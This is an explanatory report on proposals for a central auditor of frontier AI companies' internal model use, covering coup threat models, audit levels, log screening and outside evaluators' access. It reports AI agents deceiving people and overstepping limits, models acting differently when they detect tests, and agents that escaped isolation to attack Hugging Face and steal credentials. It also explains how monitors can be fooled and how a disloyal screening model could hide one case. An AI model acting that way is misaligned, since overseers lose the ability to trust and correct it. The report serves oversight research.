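# Central auditors with access to all internal use of frontier AI: capture, leaks and state pressure

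## What is a central auditor of internal AI use, and why might one be wanted?

A central auditor of internal AI use is a hypothetical single body, public or private, that could inspect how the leading AI companies use their own models. These companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others) build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Customers use these models as chatbots and coding tools. Employees get them earlier, often in stronger and less restricted versions, and outsiders mostly know only what the company decides to tell them about that internal use.

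One reason to want such an auditor is the worry that a few people could use these models to take control of a country, and do much of the preparation without outsiders noticing. An auditor with complete access might detect that preparation. But it would also hold the secrets of a whole industry, which would make it a target for people who want to corrupt it, steal from it or take it over.

### What companies do with their own models

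*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Internal use is slightly broader and covers everything that a company's staff and AI agents do with its models, including the models it also sells.

Coding agents are the clearest example of internal AI use. Anthropic's engineers can connect Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to private code and infrastructure. By the time Kwon and Casper wrote, chief executive Dario Amodei had said that AI wrote about 90 per cent of Anthropic's code. Researchers at frontier companies also use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, including those a public model would refuse. Models can also carry out AI research by designing experiments, analysing the results, writing code and launching training runs. OpenAI's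 chief executive, Sam Altman, has set a target of March 2028 for a "true automated AI researcher".

Outsiders have reason to care about how AI companies use their models internally, even if every product on sale is safe. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety research organisation Apollo Research, predicts that the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that build them. It predicts that some will never be released, because a company that automates its own research pulls further ahead of its rivals and may prefer to keep the systems that do this to itself. Kwon and Casper add that internal use is "upstream" of public use, because today's internal models help to build the models the public will get later. A defect or deliberate alteration in an internal model could therefore carry over into those later models.

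Internal models also have more freedom to act than a customer's chatbot, which cannot change the company's production systems. An internal research agent may have permission to edit code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Outsiders can learn about public products from user complaints, press coverage and outside researchers' tests, but none of these exist for a system that only employees use. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power in the United States, where government inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

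It is hard to tell from outside how carefully AI companies monitor their own use of their models. The forum post *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, based on a review of public materials, raises the concern that most internal use goes unmonitored, even when models write security-critical code or analyse the results of safety tests. Stix and colleagues are more cautious, calling it plausible that companies apply minimal scrutiny but noting that no public evidence settles the question. Part of the case for inspection is therefore that outsiders don't know what an inspector would find.

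### How a small group might seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar set out the argument about coups at length in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They begin with ordinary coups, in which a usurper needs soldiers who obey, officials who carry out orders and a workforce that keeps the economy going. Any of these people can refuse. A later Forethought article, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, gives the example of South Korea in 2024, where several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis.

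Davidson and his co-authors consider a future in which AI surpasses the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber attack, and one company can run millions of copies of it. In April 2025, they wrote that such systems were far beyond anything that existed, but could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. If they do, three risk factors would weaken the old dependence on human cooperation.

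The most visible danger is an AI workforce loyal to the head of an institution. A government or an army could replace people with systems that follow one leader's orders. Forethought does not expect this to happen by default, since many people will press for AI that obeys the law. The worry is that it could happen through confusion and haste. For example, an army close to war might buy robots whose makers trained them to follow both the law and the commander-in-chief, without settling which comes first when the two conflict.

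Secret loyalties are harder to spot, and they bear most directly on internal use. A secretly loyal model appears to serve its institution while it works for someone else. Researchers have already built crude "sleeper agents", models that hide their real aims until they can act on them. Planting a sophisticated loyalty in a major model today would take a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably notice. Once AI systems do the research, a chief executive could give them the order without involving any human staff. Each generation of models would then train the next to be loyal, and eventually one would be used in military equipment. An army that tests the equipment it buys might then be testing a model several generations after the loyalty was planted, when the model had already put extensive effort into passing.

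The remaining factor is exclusive access. Companies already use models for months before releasing them, and if AI speeds up AI research, a lead of months could become an enormous gap in capability. Within the company, access could narrow to a few people. A chief executive might demand unrestricted and unmonitored use, citing productivity or legal liability, and a head of state might demand it for national security. A small group with exclusive access to such capable models could hack military systems, plan a political takeover or design new weapons without telling any employee who might object.

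Davidson and his co-authors see company leaders, heads of state and military officials as the most likely culprits. Company executives are best placed to plant secret loyalties, while heads of state and generals are best placed to insist on open obedience from government and military systems. Either group could end up with exclusive access. The factors also reinforce one another, since a staff of obedient AI researchers would help someone plant a secret loyalty unobserved.

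No one has observed such a coup, so the argument rests on how one could happen. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson put the risk for the United States at about 10 per cent and called the number "very made up". He also said a conspirator would face a serious obstacle, because armed forces will probably run hundreds of different specialised AI systems and hidden control would have to get past the people and machines that review each design. *The coup that arrived early*, a forum critique, argues that Forethought's remedies assume a period of preparation that may already have passed. That objection concerns when a coup could happen more than how. A reader who thinks 10 per cent is far too high can still accept that the early steps of a company-led plot would show up mainly in the company's own records.

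### What logs and outside review could catch

Forethought recommends that companies log internal use systematically and review the logs for patterns, together with information about each user's role and duties. Some plots would become visible only over many sessions, because a single session may look innocent. For example, lobbying is legal, and people have to find weaknesses in software to repair them.

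AI research needs special treatment because its legitimate and illegitimate forms look alike. A safety researcher may train a model without guardrails, or with a hidden loyalty, to learn how to detect such a loyalty. Forethought suggests letting this work go ahead by default, logging it, and later checking it against what the researcher was supposed to be doing. Jobs that use a lot of computing power would need approval from more people and get a closer review, because they are more likely to produce a powerful model without guardrails or a loyalty that others cannot detect.

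On the AXRP podcast, Davidson described how a team that shapes a model's character might add an unreported extra stage at the end of training. The request, the code change and the computing time could each leave an entry in a usage log. But an internal reviewer who found those entries would ultimately report to the chief executive, who may have ordered the extra stage, and Davidson thinks chief executives face few effective checks in practice. Forethought therefore wants outside auditors to examine model internals and training data, and ideally also the training code, its detailed change history and other relevant logs.

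This kind of review can fail if the auditors' AI is weaker than the company's and misses what the company's AI has hidden. A sufficiently capable system might also compromise the monitoring itself, and a determined leader could switch off the logging. Davidson and his co-authors accept this, but they think that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who would act only if they happened to get the means, and that other powerful people would resist losing the ability to see what goes on. Kwon and Casper argue that when AI systems call on one another and alter the code they all depend on, no single checkpoint, including a periodic audit, captures the combined risk. If they are right, that is a reason to give auditors continuous access.

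Other remedies would rely less on an auditor. *Could a company overpower nations*, another forum post, suggests that companies should have to sell any model they use internally, and should train their models to obey the law instead of the company. A duty to sell would directly address exclusive access, but somebody would still have to check that the company wasn't keeping a stronger model for itself. Forethought also considers some capabilities, especially military research, too dangerous to sell openly.

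### One recipient or several

Forethought recommends that companies disclose who is using AI, for what, and with how much computing power. Where publishing this would endanger security or trade secrets, it says the public should get a redacted version and the full information should go to a large number of the company's own employees, executive-branch officials, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as government AI safety institutes and independent auditors. Davidson and his co-authors apply the same principle to dangerous capabilities and strongly advise against letting only one actor have them. They also oppose merging AI development into a single national project unless other risks make it necessary.

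Other proposals spread the work among several bodies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an ecosystem of private auditors, some commercial and some non-profit, who would examine companies as organisations, including their internal use of AI. Stix and colleagues recommend two oversight bodies inside each company, plus disclosure to selected outsiders such as government agencies.

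A central auditor can be understood as the limiting case of several of these proposals, though none of them includes a single body with access to everything. Kwon and Casper's diagnosis implies that auditors need continuous access instead of occasional visits. Brundage and colleagues extend inspection from one model to the whole company, and the highest of their four AI Assurance Levels would let an auditor rule out material deception by the company. If both ideas were applied to every leading company and one body received the results, that body would be a central auditor. One could also arise without being planned, for instance if a government named one agency to receive every company's logs, or if only one firm had the skill and security to do the work.

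### Seeing, publishing and stopping

A central auditor could have three separate powers, which arguments about such a body often treat as one. It could see, meaning that it has access to logs, code, models and staff. It could publish, meaning that it can tell others what it has seen. It could also stop a training run, a use of a model or a release, or punish the company afterwards. An auditor that can only see depends on somebody else to act, and can do little if that is the person or organization it suspects. If an auditor has the power to stop things but no access, it has to act on what the company tells it.

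Brundage and colleagues deliberately give their auditors wide access but leave the power to stop anything with others. The auditors would publish a summary or a redacted report, and give the full text to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Forethought places some of the power to stop companies with the state, and suggests that regulation could make them seek approval before certain dangerous developments or deployments.

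An auditor's powers also depend on its legal form. A private auditor usually works under contract, and its influence comes from the investors, insurers and customers who rely on its opinion. A public regulator answers to the state and can demand documents and impose penalties. A third kind of body audits the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit of this kind, modelled on the PCAOB, the US board that inspects the auditors of listed companies. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation, though this would not by itself halt anything at an AI company. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues draw on nine auditing regimes in other industries to work out when a state should audit advanced AI itself, when it should support private auditors, and when it should do both.

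Choosing an auditor to help prevent coups is difficult because a head of state could be the one attempting a coup. A regulator under the executive would report to one of the people it is meant to guard against. It could also miss the government's own use of AI as a customer, since government contracts often forbid the company to retain any data, as the later Forethought article notes. That article therefore proposes separate logs of government use, automatic alerts to courts or congressional committees, and more capacity for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

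A central auditor could fail in at least four ways. It could be captured and serve the companies it inspects, perhaps because they pay its fees or hire its staff. A spy or a careless employee at the auditor could leak several companies' information at once, which would otherwise take break-ins at each of them. A government could use a dismissal, a budget cut or a secret demand to make the auditor ignore problems or hand over what it holds. And the auditor's staff could misuse their access for profit, for blackmail or to help a small group seize power.

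## What would the auditor see, and what power would that give it?

The damage that a captured, careless or corrupt auditor could do depends on what it can see. Full access would reveal far more than chatbot conversations, because so much of an AI company's work now passes through its models. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, from September 2026, reports Anthropic's estimate that AI collaborates with people or takes the lead on more than 90 per cent of the company's AI research and development. A complete log of the activity of Anthropic's model, Claude, would therefore record nearly all of the company's work.

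### The inventory

The usage log shows who asked a model for what, and what the model did. To find out why, an auditor would also want the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the company's safeguards. Companies also save checkpoints, copies of the weights from different moments in training, and an auditor could compare them to find when a suspicious behaviour first appeared. The training code and data could show how it got there. According to Forethought, planting a secret loyalty may take very specific techniques that are much easier to detect with access to both.

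Compute accounts show which jobs used the company's chips. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare the computing power a company declares with the amount its machines logged. A gap might mean bad bookkeeping or a training run the company didn't declare.

The rest of the inventory concerns people and includes incident reports, staff interviews, internal messages, board minutes, approval emails and signed statements by managers. Brundage and colleagues also list casual conversations with employees. These sources help an auditor judge how far to trust the technical records, for instance by showing who wrote a document and what incentives that person had.

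The list is long because an auditor can assess one part of a company correctly and still misjudge the whole. A company's public chatbot may have good safeguards while an internal research model with wider permissions has poor ones. The company may also change the software around a model, for example by giving the model a new tool, so earlier tests no longer describe the system staff use.

Companies already show outsiders some of this. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's terms for four outside assessors, which cover checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems where an evaluation needs them. Anthropic has gone further with the non-profit evaluator METR, but it withholds customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.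 A central auditor with full visibility would see those too.

### Why auditors want to look inside the model

Recent models can often tell when they are being tested, which makes it less reliable to audit a finished model simply by asking it questions and grading the answers. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed the passages of reasoning where OpenAI's o3 speculated that it was being tested. The model's rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. An outside auditor would need permission to edit the model's reasoning to run the same experiment.

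Reading a model's written reasoning isn't enough either. When Anthropic tested its model Mythos Preview, the model wrote down a suspicion of being tested 0.8 per cent of the time, while its internal activity showed signs of an unwritten suspicion 6.5 per cent of the time. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to see activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer. It also asks for versions with reduced safeguards and for permission to fine-tune, which means training the model a little further to see how it then behaves.

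How much an auditor gains from deeper access depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying their size, their number of queries and their depth of access to a model. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Access was decisive for catching a developer who had swapped the model's real answer for its answer to some other input. In a test of detecting lies told by four large language models, the gain came from letting the auditor see one hidden layer rather than none. Seeing more layers did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

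The first two experiments used small models that the researchers had built for the purpose, and none of the three tested usage logs or staff records. Still, looking for a secret loyalty is much closer to catching manipulation than to measuring fairness. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

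### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how confident the auditor can be in its conclusions. Each level adds to the access given at the level below. The costs are for one company, and Brundage and colleagues give them only as rough estimates with very high uncertainty.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access added | Can detect | Can miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
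|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; its reasoning; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Any intentional concealment; undisclosed systems and training runs | Feasible now |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | A partial view inside key systems; samples of logs and training data; compute records; interviews in several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
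| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models from the inside; detailed logs; safety-related messages; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring; collusion among several parties; tampered hardware | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

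An AAL-1 auditor would typically conclude that it found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that one system could reliably assist with novel cyber attacks. An AAL-3 auditor could say that it sees every major training run and deployment as it happens, and that the compute accounts rule out undisclosed runs above an agreed size.

"All internal use" implies at least AAL-3, the first level at which everything a company does is in scope by default. An AAL-1 audit reveals little about internal deployment. An AAL-2 auditor works from samples and has to assume that they are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving it.

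An auditor meant to guard against a coup would probably need AAL-4, because its suspects include the chief executive. AAL-3 assumes that the monitoring works as intended, and its compute accounting is good at finding major training runs. But changing an existing model's loyalties could take much less computing power than training a new one, and only AAL-4 is meant to detect fairly small hidden runs. Brundage and colleagues write that a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

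For now they recommend only AAL-1 for frontier AI in general, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Some of the AAL-4 methods resemble arms control more than accounting. Inspectors would arrive unannounced, chips would supply cryptographic proof of how they were configured, and auditors would destroy sample hardware to check it for tampering. A government would probably have to take part, to enforce the regime and to give the auditors access to national security information.

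Several million dollars a year per company would be a small price for protection against a coup. But an auditor that screens every session may cost more than this estimate, because its computing bill would grow with the company's use of AI.

Both upper levels are also designed for more than one auditor. At AAL-3, several accredited auditors share the work, and an oversight body reads their unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. The arrangement depends on at least one auditor being honest and competent. AAL-4 calls for independently selected teams with no shared dependencies. A central auditor could employ several teams, but they would share a boss and a budget. The central auditor would have all the access that Brundage and colleagues describe without one of the main safeguards they attach to it.

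### How to review logs that nobody could read in full

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint. People could not read everything these agents do, so a reviewer has to narrow the material down in stages.

The first stage is to record every session, ideally in a form that reveals later changes. Software then screens the records. Some screening can happen before an action takes effect, so the software can block it, and some happens afterwards, when patterns across many sessions may be visible. Reviewers also draw a random sample that includes sessions the software passed, to estimate what it missed. People read the most worrying flags and some of the sample. If a case still looks wrong, they escalate it to someone who can question staff, suspend access or report the matter outside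 the company.

Anthropic's monitoring reduces a very large volume of activity to a small number of cases. One system checks every agent action before execution. In August it analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or about 21,000 that month. A separate system checks activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person. Anthropic reported these figures about its own monitoring, and they do not show how much abuse the monitors miss.

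An example with invented numbers shows why the narrowing is so hard to do well. Suppose that a company logs 1,000,000 sessions a day and that exactly one of them is serious abuse. The screening software catches 90 per cent of abuse and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everything else. That sounds like a good filter. But 0.1 per cent of 999,999 innocent sessions is about 1,000 false alarms a day, and the software adds a true alarm on nine days out of ten. The chance that any particular flag is real is therefore

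0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.0009,

or about one in 1,100. The low figure comes from the rarity of abuse, and even a considerably better filter would leave most flags false.

If people read 50 randomly chosen flags a week, they would find a real case about once every five months. Ranking the flags or adding a second filter would improve on that. If the second filter kept 90 per cent of the real cases and threw out 99 per cent of the false ones, about ten false alarms a day would remain, and roughly one flag in 13 would be real. However, the two filters together would miss 19 per cent of abuse instead of 10, and the calculation assumes that the second filter doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Random sampling is no substitute for filtering, because a team that read 1,000 random sessions every day would expect to find the abusive one about once in three years.

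An auditor looking for abuse must therefore read a great many confidential sessions that involve none. In this example, the first filter alone would produce about 365,000 false alarms a year from a single company. The innocent sessions most likely to set off an alarm are those that look like abuse, such as security testing and research on hidden loyalties, and a thief would pick out much the same sessions. Because some plots only show up over weeks, reviewers would also have to link sessions by user, which means keeping a file on each employee.

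### What the auditor could do with its access

The auditor could abuse its access by using the companies' models for its own ends. Evaluators need helpful-only models, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a malicious evaluator could ask such a model for help with a cyber attack. They treat this as an extreme case, and think that technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably control the risks of wider access.

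A central auditor would be a harder case than the evaluators they have in mind, because it would have unrestricted models from every leading company. Forethought wants auditors to share in the most advanced AI research capabilities so that nobody can plant a loyalty that others can't detect. That advice depends on having several recipients who monitor one another. If only one outside body receives these capabilities, its leaders come close to having the exclusive access that it exists to prevent.

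Computing power sets some limit on an auditor's misuse of a model, because running one on a large scale takes a lot of chips, and whoever owns them might notice. But Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to have test environments that the company can't observe, so that it can't prepare its models for the tests. The same privacy would hide misuse by the auditor, so somebody other than the company would have to log what the auditor does and read the log.

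No central auditor of AI exists, so we can only infer what one could do with knowledge alone. An inspector who learned that a large training run had failed, or that a company was about to double its chip order, could certainly trade on it by buying or selling shares in a supplier or a listed rival before the news came out. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit, but that rule alone wouldn't stop them from trading in its supplier's shares.

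The auditor could also favour a competitor. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work for several AI companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Someone could also do it on purpose. A central auditor's staff would know which lines of research had failed at one company while another was still funding them, and mentioning this in conversation could save the second company months of work without leaving a written record.

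Threats would work even if the auditor never carried them out. Internal messages contain embarrassing remarks, legal worries and doubts about products, and the log would show what each executive had asked an unrestricted model to do. The auditor would gain leverage over an executive by letting them know it had read a particular exchange, even if the exchange showed no wrongdoing.

Selective silence is probably the hardest abuse to detect, because outsiders can't tell a suppressed finding from a clean result. It is also what a person planning a coup would most want from an auditor. The oversight body that Brundage and colleagues propose for AAL-3 would help if it rechecks some of the raw records itself, since the auditor can leave findings out of its reports.

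Charnock and colleagues describe "structured access", in which evaluators study a model through an interface and never hold its weights. This makes the model harder to steal, and secure computing environments can add further protection. Neither would do much to stop an inspector from trading on what they remember, using it to make threats, or staying silent about it.

### Whose AI would read the logs?

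An auditor would need AI to screen a million sessions a day, and it would want models good enough to follow the research in them. The companies under inspection make the best models. Forethought warns that if AI development were merged into a single project, the AI systems carrying out its audits might themselves have secret loyalties. An outside auditor that gets its tools from the companies it inspects could have the same problem.

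In the invented example, a disloyal screening model could treat 999,999 sessions a day correctly and fail to flag only the one that mattered. Nobody would find the change in the statistics, because the average number of flags would fall from about 1,001 a day to about 1,000, and chance alone would typically move that count by about 30 in either direction.

The auditor could test the model on known cases of abuse and count how many it caught. This is a sensible check against ordinary errors but a weaker one against deliberate disloyalty, because a model that detects a test may behave well during it. Apollo Research has found evidence that current models sometimes detect tests. The auditor could also examine the weights and training data of its own tools. But there would be far too much data for people to read, so the auditor would need another AI system to read it, and the same doubt would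 apply to that system.

Using models from several companies looks more promising. Forethought expects that AI systems from rival projects with similar capabilities could monitor each other, and a loyalty planted in one company's model is unlikely to be in a competitor's. The auditor would then be showing one company's secrets to another company's model, so it would have to run that model on machines the model's maker can't access. The method also fails if one company gets far ahead, because its rivals' models may no longer understand what they are checking. The auditor could then fall back on an older model or one it had trained itself, which might be easier to trust but would understand less of what it read.

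## How much do outside evaluators see inside AI companies today?

Nobody outside the leading AI companies can yet see everything those companies do with their models. The closest precedent is probably a pilot in early 2026, in which the non-profit evaluator METR examined internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Other evaluators usually see only a small part of one company at a time.

### One evaluator at four companies

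In its pilot, METR investigated whether AI agents working inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the findings and describes how METR gathered the evidence.

Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. Some of this information came from a questionnaire, and OpenAI updated its answers in June, when METR (2026) tested the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model.

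METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote one public report within those limits. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft and made minor edits after hearing their comments, but they had no right to approve the text. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but the following month OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

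METR ran its own tests as well as using what the companies told it. According to its *Progress Report March* (2026), it gave agents eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. One of its researchers also spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes. This matters because a model, unlike a person, has to do its hard thinking in writing. A member of Anthropic's staff had set up this test separately from the four-company exercise, and of all the evidence, it depended least on what a company chose to hand over.

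METR's main conclusion was that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it robust. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected both to become more plausible within months. It also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

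The companies could limit what the public learned in several ways. Any of them could silently leave the pilot until it approved the release of its information. Since METR wrote the private reports before that approval, a company could apparently have read its own report, disliked it and left. Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public fact about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits this was subjective.

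METR also chose to hold some things back. It says it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected which redactions it contested. In some cases it dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out a claim that one can't defend is ordinary care. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This matters more, because the main advantage of letting one body see four companies is that it can compare them, and the public got very little of that comparison.

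METR relies on AI companies for access, not payment, so money does not explain this caution. Its website says that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies provide access and tokens (free use of their models). In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it can't do this work without access to non-public models, which only the companies can grant. In a disclosure quoted in WAMC's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR said that its access and free computing power "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies".

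Other evaluators have even less leverage. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, five business days to evaluate the Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four, WAMC reports. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, says the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations.

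The pilot also had a different purpose from a coup audit, because METR was looking for agents that might act without human permission. If an executive told agents to plant a secret loyalty, the agents would have permission, so their work would not count as a rogue deployment. Much of the same evidence would be useful for both purposes, but METR's reassuring findings about agents don't cover the people who direct them.

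### Six days with the Hugging Face records

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to a summary by the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack, running code on Hugging Face's servers, stealing credentials and copying private code. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

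OpenAI let METR investigate. METR assigned two of its staff and brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI. They published their findings on 26 August. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, the three initially had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

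If the three had divided the agents' messages and files equally and worked eight hours on each of the six days, each would have had to read one about every seven seconds, and that doesn't count the time needed to look at what the agents did. They gave most of the reading to AI agents instead. They acknowledge in their report that these agents have much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers, and Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Finding a trustworthy AI to read the logs has therefore already been a problem, even in a fairly easy case where the investigators knew that an attack had happened and roughly when. An auditor looking for a secret plot would not know whether there was anything to find.

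OpenAI's staff disagreed about how much the investigators should see. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says Mia Glaese, a vice president for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had assigned to work with METR, worried that METR wouldn't get enough access. In the end, OpenAI allowed what the Journal calls a limited inquiry.

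Redaction was a bigger issue in a second project, which METR and Redwood carried out at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could study internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but someone accompanied them on site, and they used OpenAI devices that never left the building.

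OpenAI received a 61-page report from this project, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had redacted. In the four-company pilot, METR had been free to warn readers about a redaction that affected its conclusions. The two evaluators saw more of OpenAI's systems than METR had seen in the spring, but they could tell the public less about redactions. They said they expected more transparency next time.

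### What the companies promised in September

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the company as on the model. For example, somebody has to check whether the monitors cover everywhere the model runs.

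In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to pace its development of frontier AI, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access".

Employee-level access is a less clear standard than it sounds. An employee can search the company's code, read internal chat and ask a colleague why something looks odd, but many employees can't open every file, and managers can dismiss them. In October METR offered a more practical standard. According to Mother Jones, it said that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee who studies similar questions.

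Access alone would not be enough. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. None of the September pledges gave evaluators the power to stop anything.

### Anthropic's agreements with Accenture and METR

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in mid-September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes testing models and assessing whether they behave as intended. Anthropic pays for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies were already commercial partners and have run a joint business group since announcing their partnership in December 2025.

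A group of evaluators objected to arrangements like this in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A harsh report on Anthropic's safety could damage a partnership through which Accenture earns money from Anthropic's products. When NPR asked about the potential conflict, Accenture referred it to press releases that didn't mention one, and Anthropic did not reply.

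Accenture also fits poorly with standards that Anthropic set out a month later. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants outside evaluators to have enough expertise and access, freedom to publish, and financial and operational independence from the company they evaluate. Anthropic pays Accenture and runs a joint business with it, so it is hard to see how Accenture meets the independence standard.

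METR comes much closer. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about the few categories of information that the company withholds.

The publication terms are also much better than those METR had accepted before. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the contents. If it does comment, readers will at least know that something is missing and whether METR objected.

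Anthropic seems to have shifted its position somewhat to reach these terms. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR published its own proposals, which included private interviews with staff.

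Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

METR had already reviewed chapters of Anthropic's risk reports under a more limited arrangement. For one review, it saw five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Reviewers who work this way mostly learn about the topics the company chose to write about, while a team inside the company can look for topics the report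 left out.

Six people may be too few to do this well. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says this comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security is much more positive and hopes the arrangement will become standard.

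Six people with free access can find serious problems in the places they look, which is more than outsiders could do before. But they can't read the work of all Anthropic's internal agents, so they can't rule out problems elsewhere.

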